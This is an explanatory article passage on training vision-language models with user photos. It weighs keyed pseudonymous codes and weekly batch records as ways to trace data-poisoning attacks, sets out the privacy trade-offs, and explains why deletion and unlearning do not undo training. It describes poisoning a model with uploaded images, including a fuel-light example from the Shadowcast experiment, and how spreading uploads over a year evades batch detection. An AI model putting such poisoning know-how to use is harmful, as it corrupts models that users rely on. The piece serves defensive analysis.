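Here H is a function that turns its inputs into a code, a string of characters that nobody can in practice turn back into the inputs. Two pictures sent from the same account in March get the same code, and a picture sent from it in April gets a different one. A small team that holds the key can work out which account has which code, but the people who train the model cannot. Once the team destroys the key, nobody can trace a code to its account.

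Deciding how long to keep the key is difficult. Even a picture OpenAI collected for GPT-5.2 on the last day of August 2025 would have been 102 days old when the model came out. If the company had destroyed the key after 90 days, it would have been gone before the public could notice anything strange about the model. Keeping the key for a year would make it easier to catch attackers, but would expose honest users for about four times as long.

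The codes can also identify a person without the key. If the same code appears on photos of a rash, a prescription and an addressed envelope, anyone who sees all three can tell who has the rash. Changing the codes every month limits this, and the developer could delete them from the training set when it destroys the key.

As long as the key exists, someone can steal it or demand it. Between January and June 2026, government agencies made 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of users' data and 620 for other information about users. A company that can identify who sent a training picture may have to do so for a court as well as for its own security team. But such a key would have let OpenAI warn the people whose pictures its agents had posted.

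Batch records avoid most of these problems because they contain nothing about individual accounts. For each batch of training examples, the developer records the source, the week users sent them, the filters it applied and the models it trained on them. OpenAI seems to keep similar records, since it knew that the 53 images came from users but could not say which ones. PetaPixel reports that OpenAI declined to explain how it knew.

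Suppose a developer divides 100,000 user images from one year into 52 weekly batches of about 1,900. The attacker in the earlier example needed 12.5 days to send 12,500 poisoned pictures, so they would all fall into two or three batches. If the developer found a few of them, it could check which weeks they came from, discard those batches and retrain. It would lose 4% to 6% of its user images and would not need to know who the attacker was.

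An attacker could defeat this by spreading his uploads over the whole year, which would take him time but little else. Batch records are still probably the best place to start, because they cost little, don't expose anyone, and also help with ordinary mistakes, such as a faulty filter that let bad data through for a week. Temporary codes are harder to justify until a developer has some evidence of such attacks.

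### What happens if a user deletes the picture later?

Deleting a chat or opting out can keep a picture out of future training, but it doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient(old weights, batch)

The gradient is the direction of weight change that would make the model worse at the examples in the batch, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Each example in LLaVA's second training stage contributed to only about three updates, but the first of these slightly changed the weights, and every later update built on that change. No part of the finished model comes from that example alone, so the developer cannot simply subtract it.

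The reliable way to remove an example's influence is to retrain without it, starting from a copy of the model saved before the example was used. Developers would not retrain a large commercial model because one person deleted a photo. Quicker methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust a finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, but it is hard to prove that they have removed all of that data's influence.

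The main consumer settings do less than this. ChatGPT's opt-out covers only later conversations, but Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* quotes a broader promise from Meta about its Muse assistant: "Changes to this setting also apply to previous interactions." Meta says it won't use a person's interactions to develop AI while the setting is off, so turning it off should keep old chats out of new training. In the quoted statement, Meta doesn't promise to remove anything from models it has already trained.

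Anthropic describes the limits most openly. It says in its training notice that people may have a legal right to delete or correct personal data, but that "these rights are limited" and requests about its training dataset are complex to handle. If Claude gives out wrong personal information, Anthropic will make a reasonable effort to correct it, but "it may not always be possible". Anthropic also says that models do not store text "like a database" and cannot access the original training data once training ends. This is a fair description of how models work, and it means that deleting a file from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it.

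The notice also allows Anthropic to reuse the same material to train newer models. When deciding how long to keep personal data, the company considers how long the models trained on it stay in service and how long it needs the data to "investigate, reproduce or explain a model's behavior". An engineer investigating a suspected poisoning attack would need that data. But the company may also keep honest people's data for as long as anyone might have questions about an old model.

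De-identification also makes deletion harder. If OpenAI cannot tell whose picture its agents posted, it presumably cannot find a particular user's pictures in its training data when that user asks it to delete them. The user could send the picture again so that the company could search for its fingerprint, but they would then be giving the company the photo they want it to delete.

Deleting poisoned images from the dataset also leaves the current model unchanged, so a developer that discovers them has to find nearly all of them and then retrain. Suppose it finds 60 of 100 poisoned fuel-light pictures and retrains without them. In the Shadowcast experiment, 30 such pictures were enough for the attack to succeed more than 60% of the time, so the 40 that remain might still make the new model misread the light.
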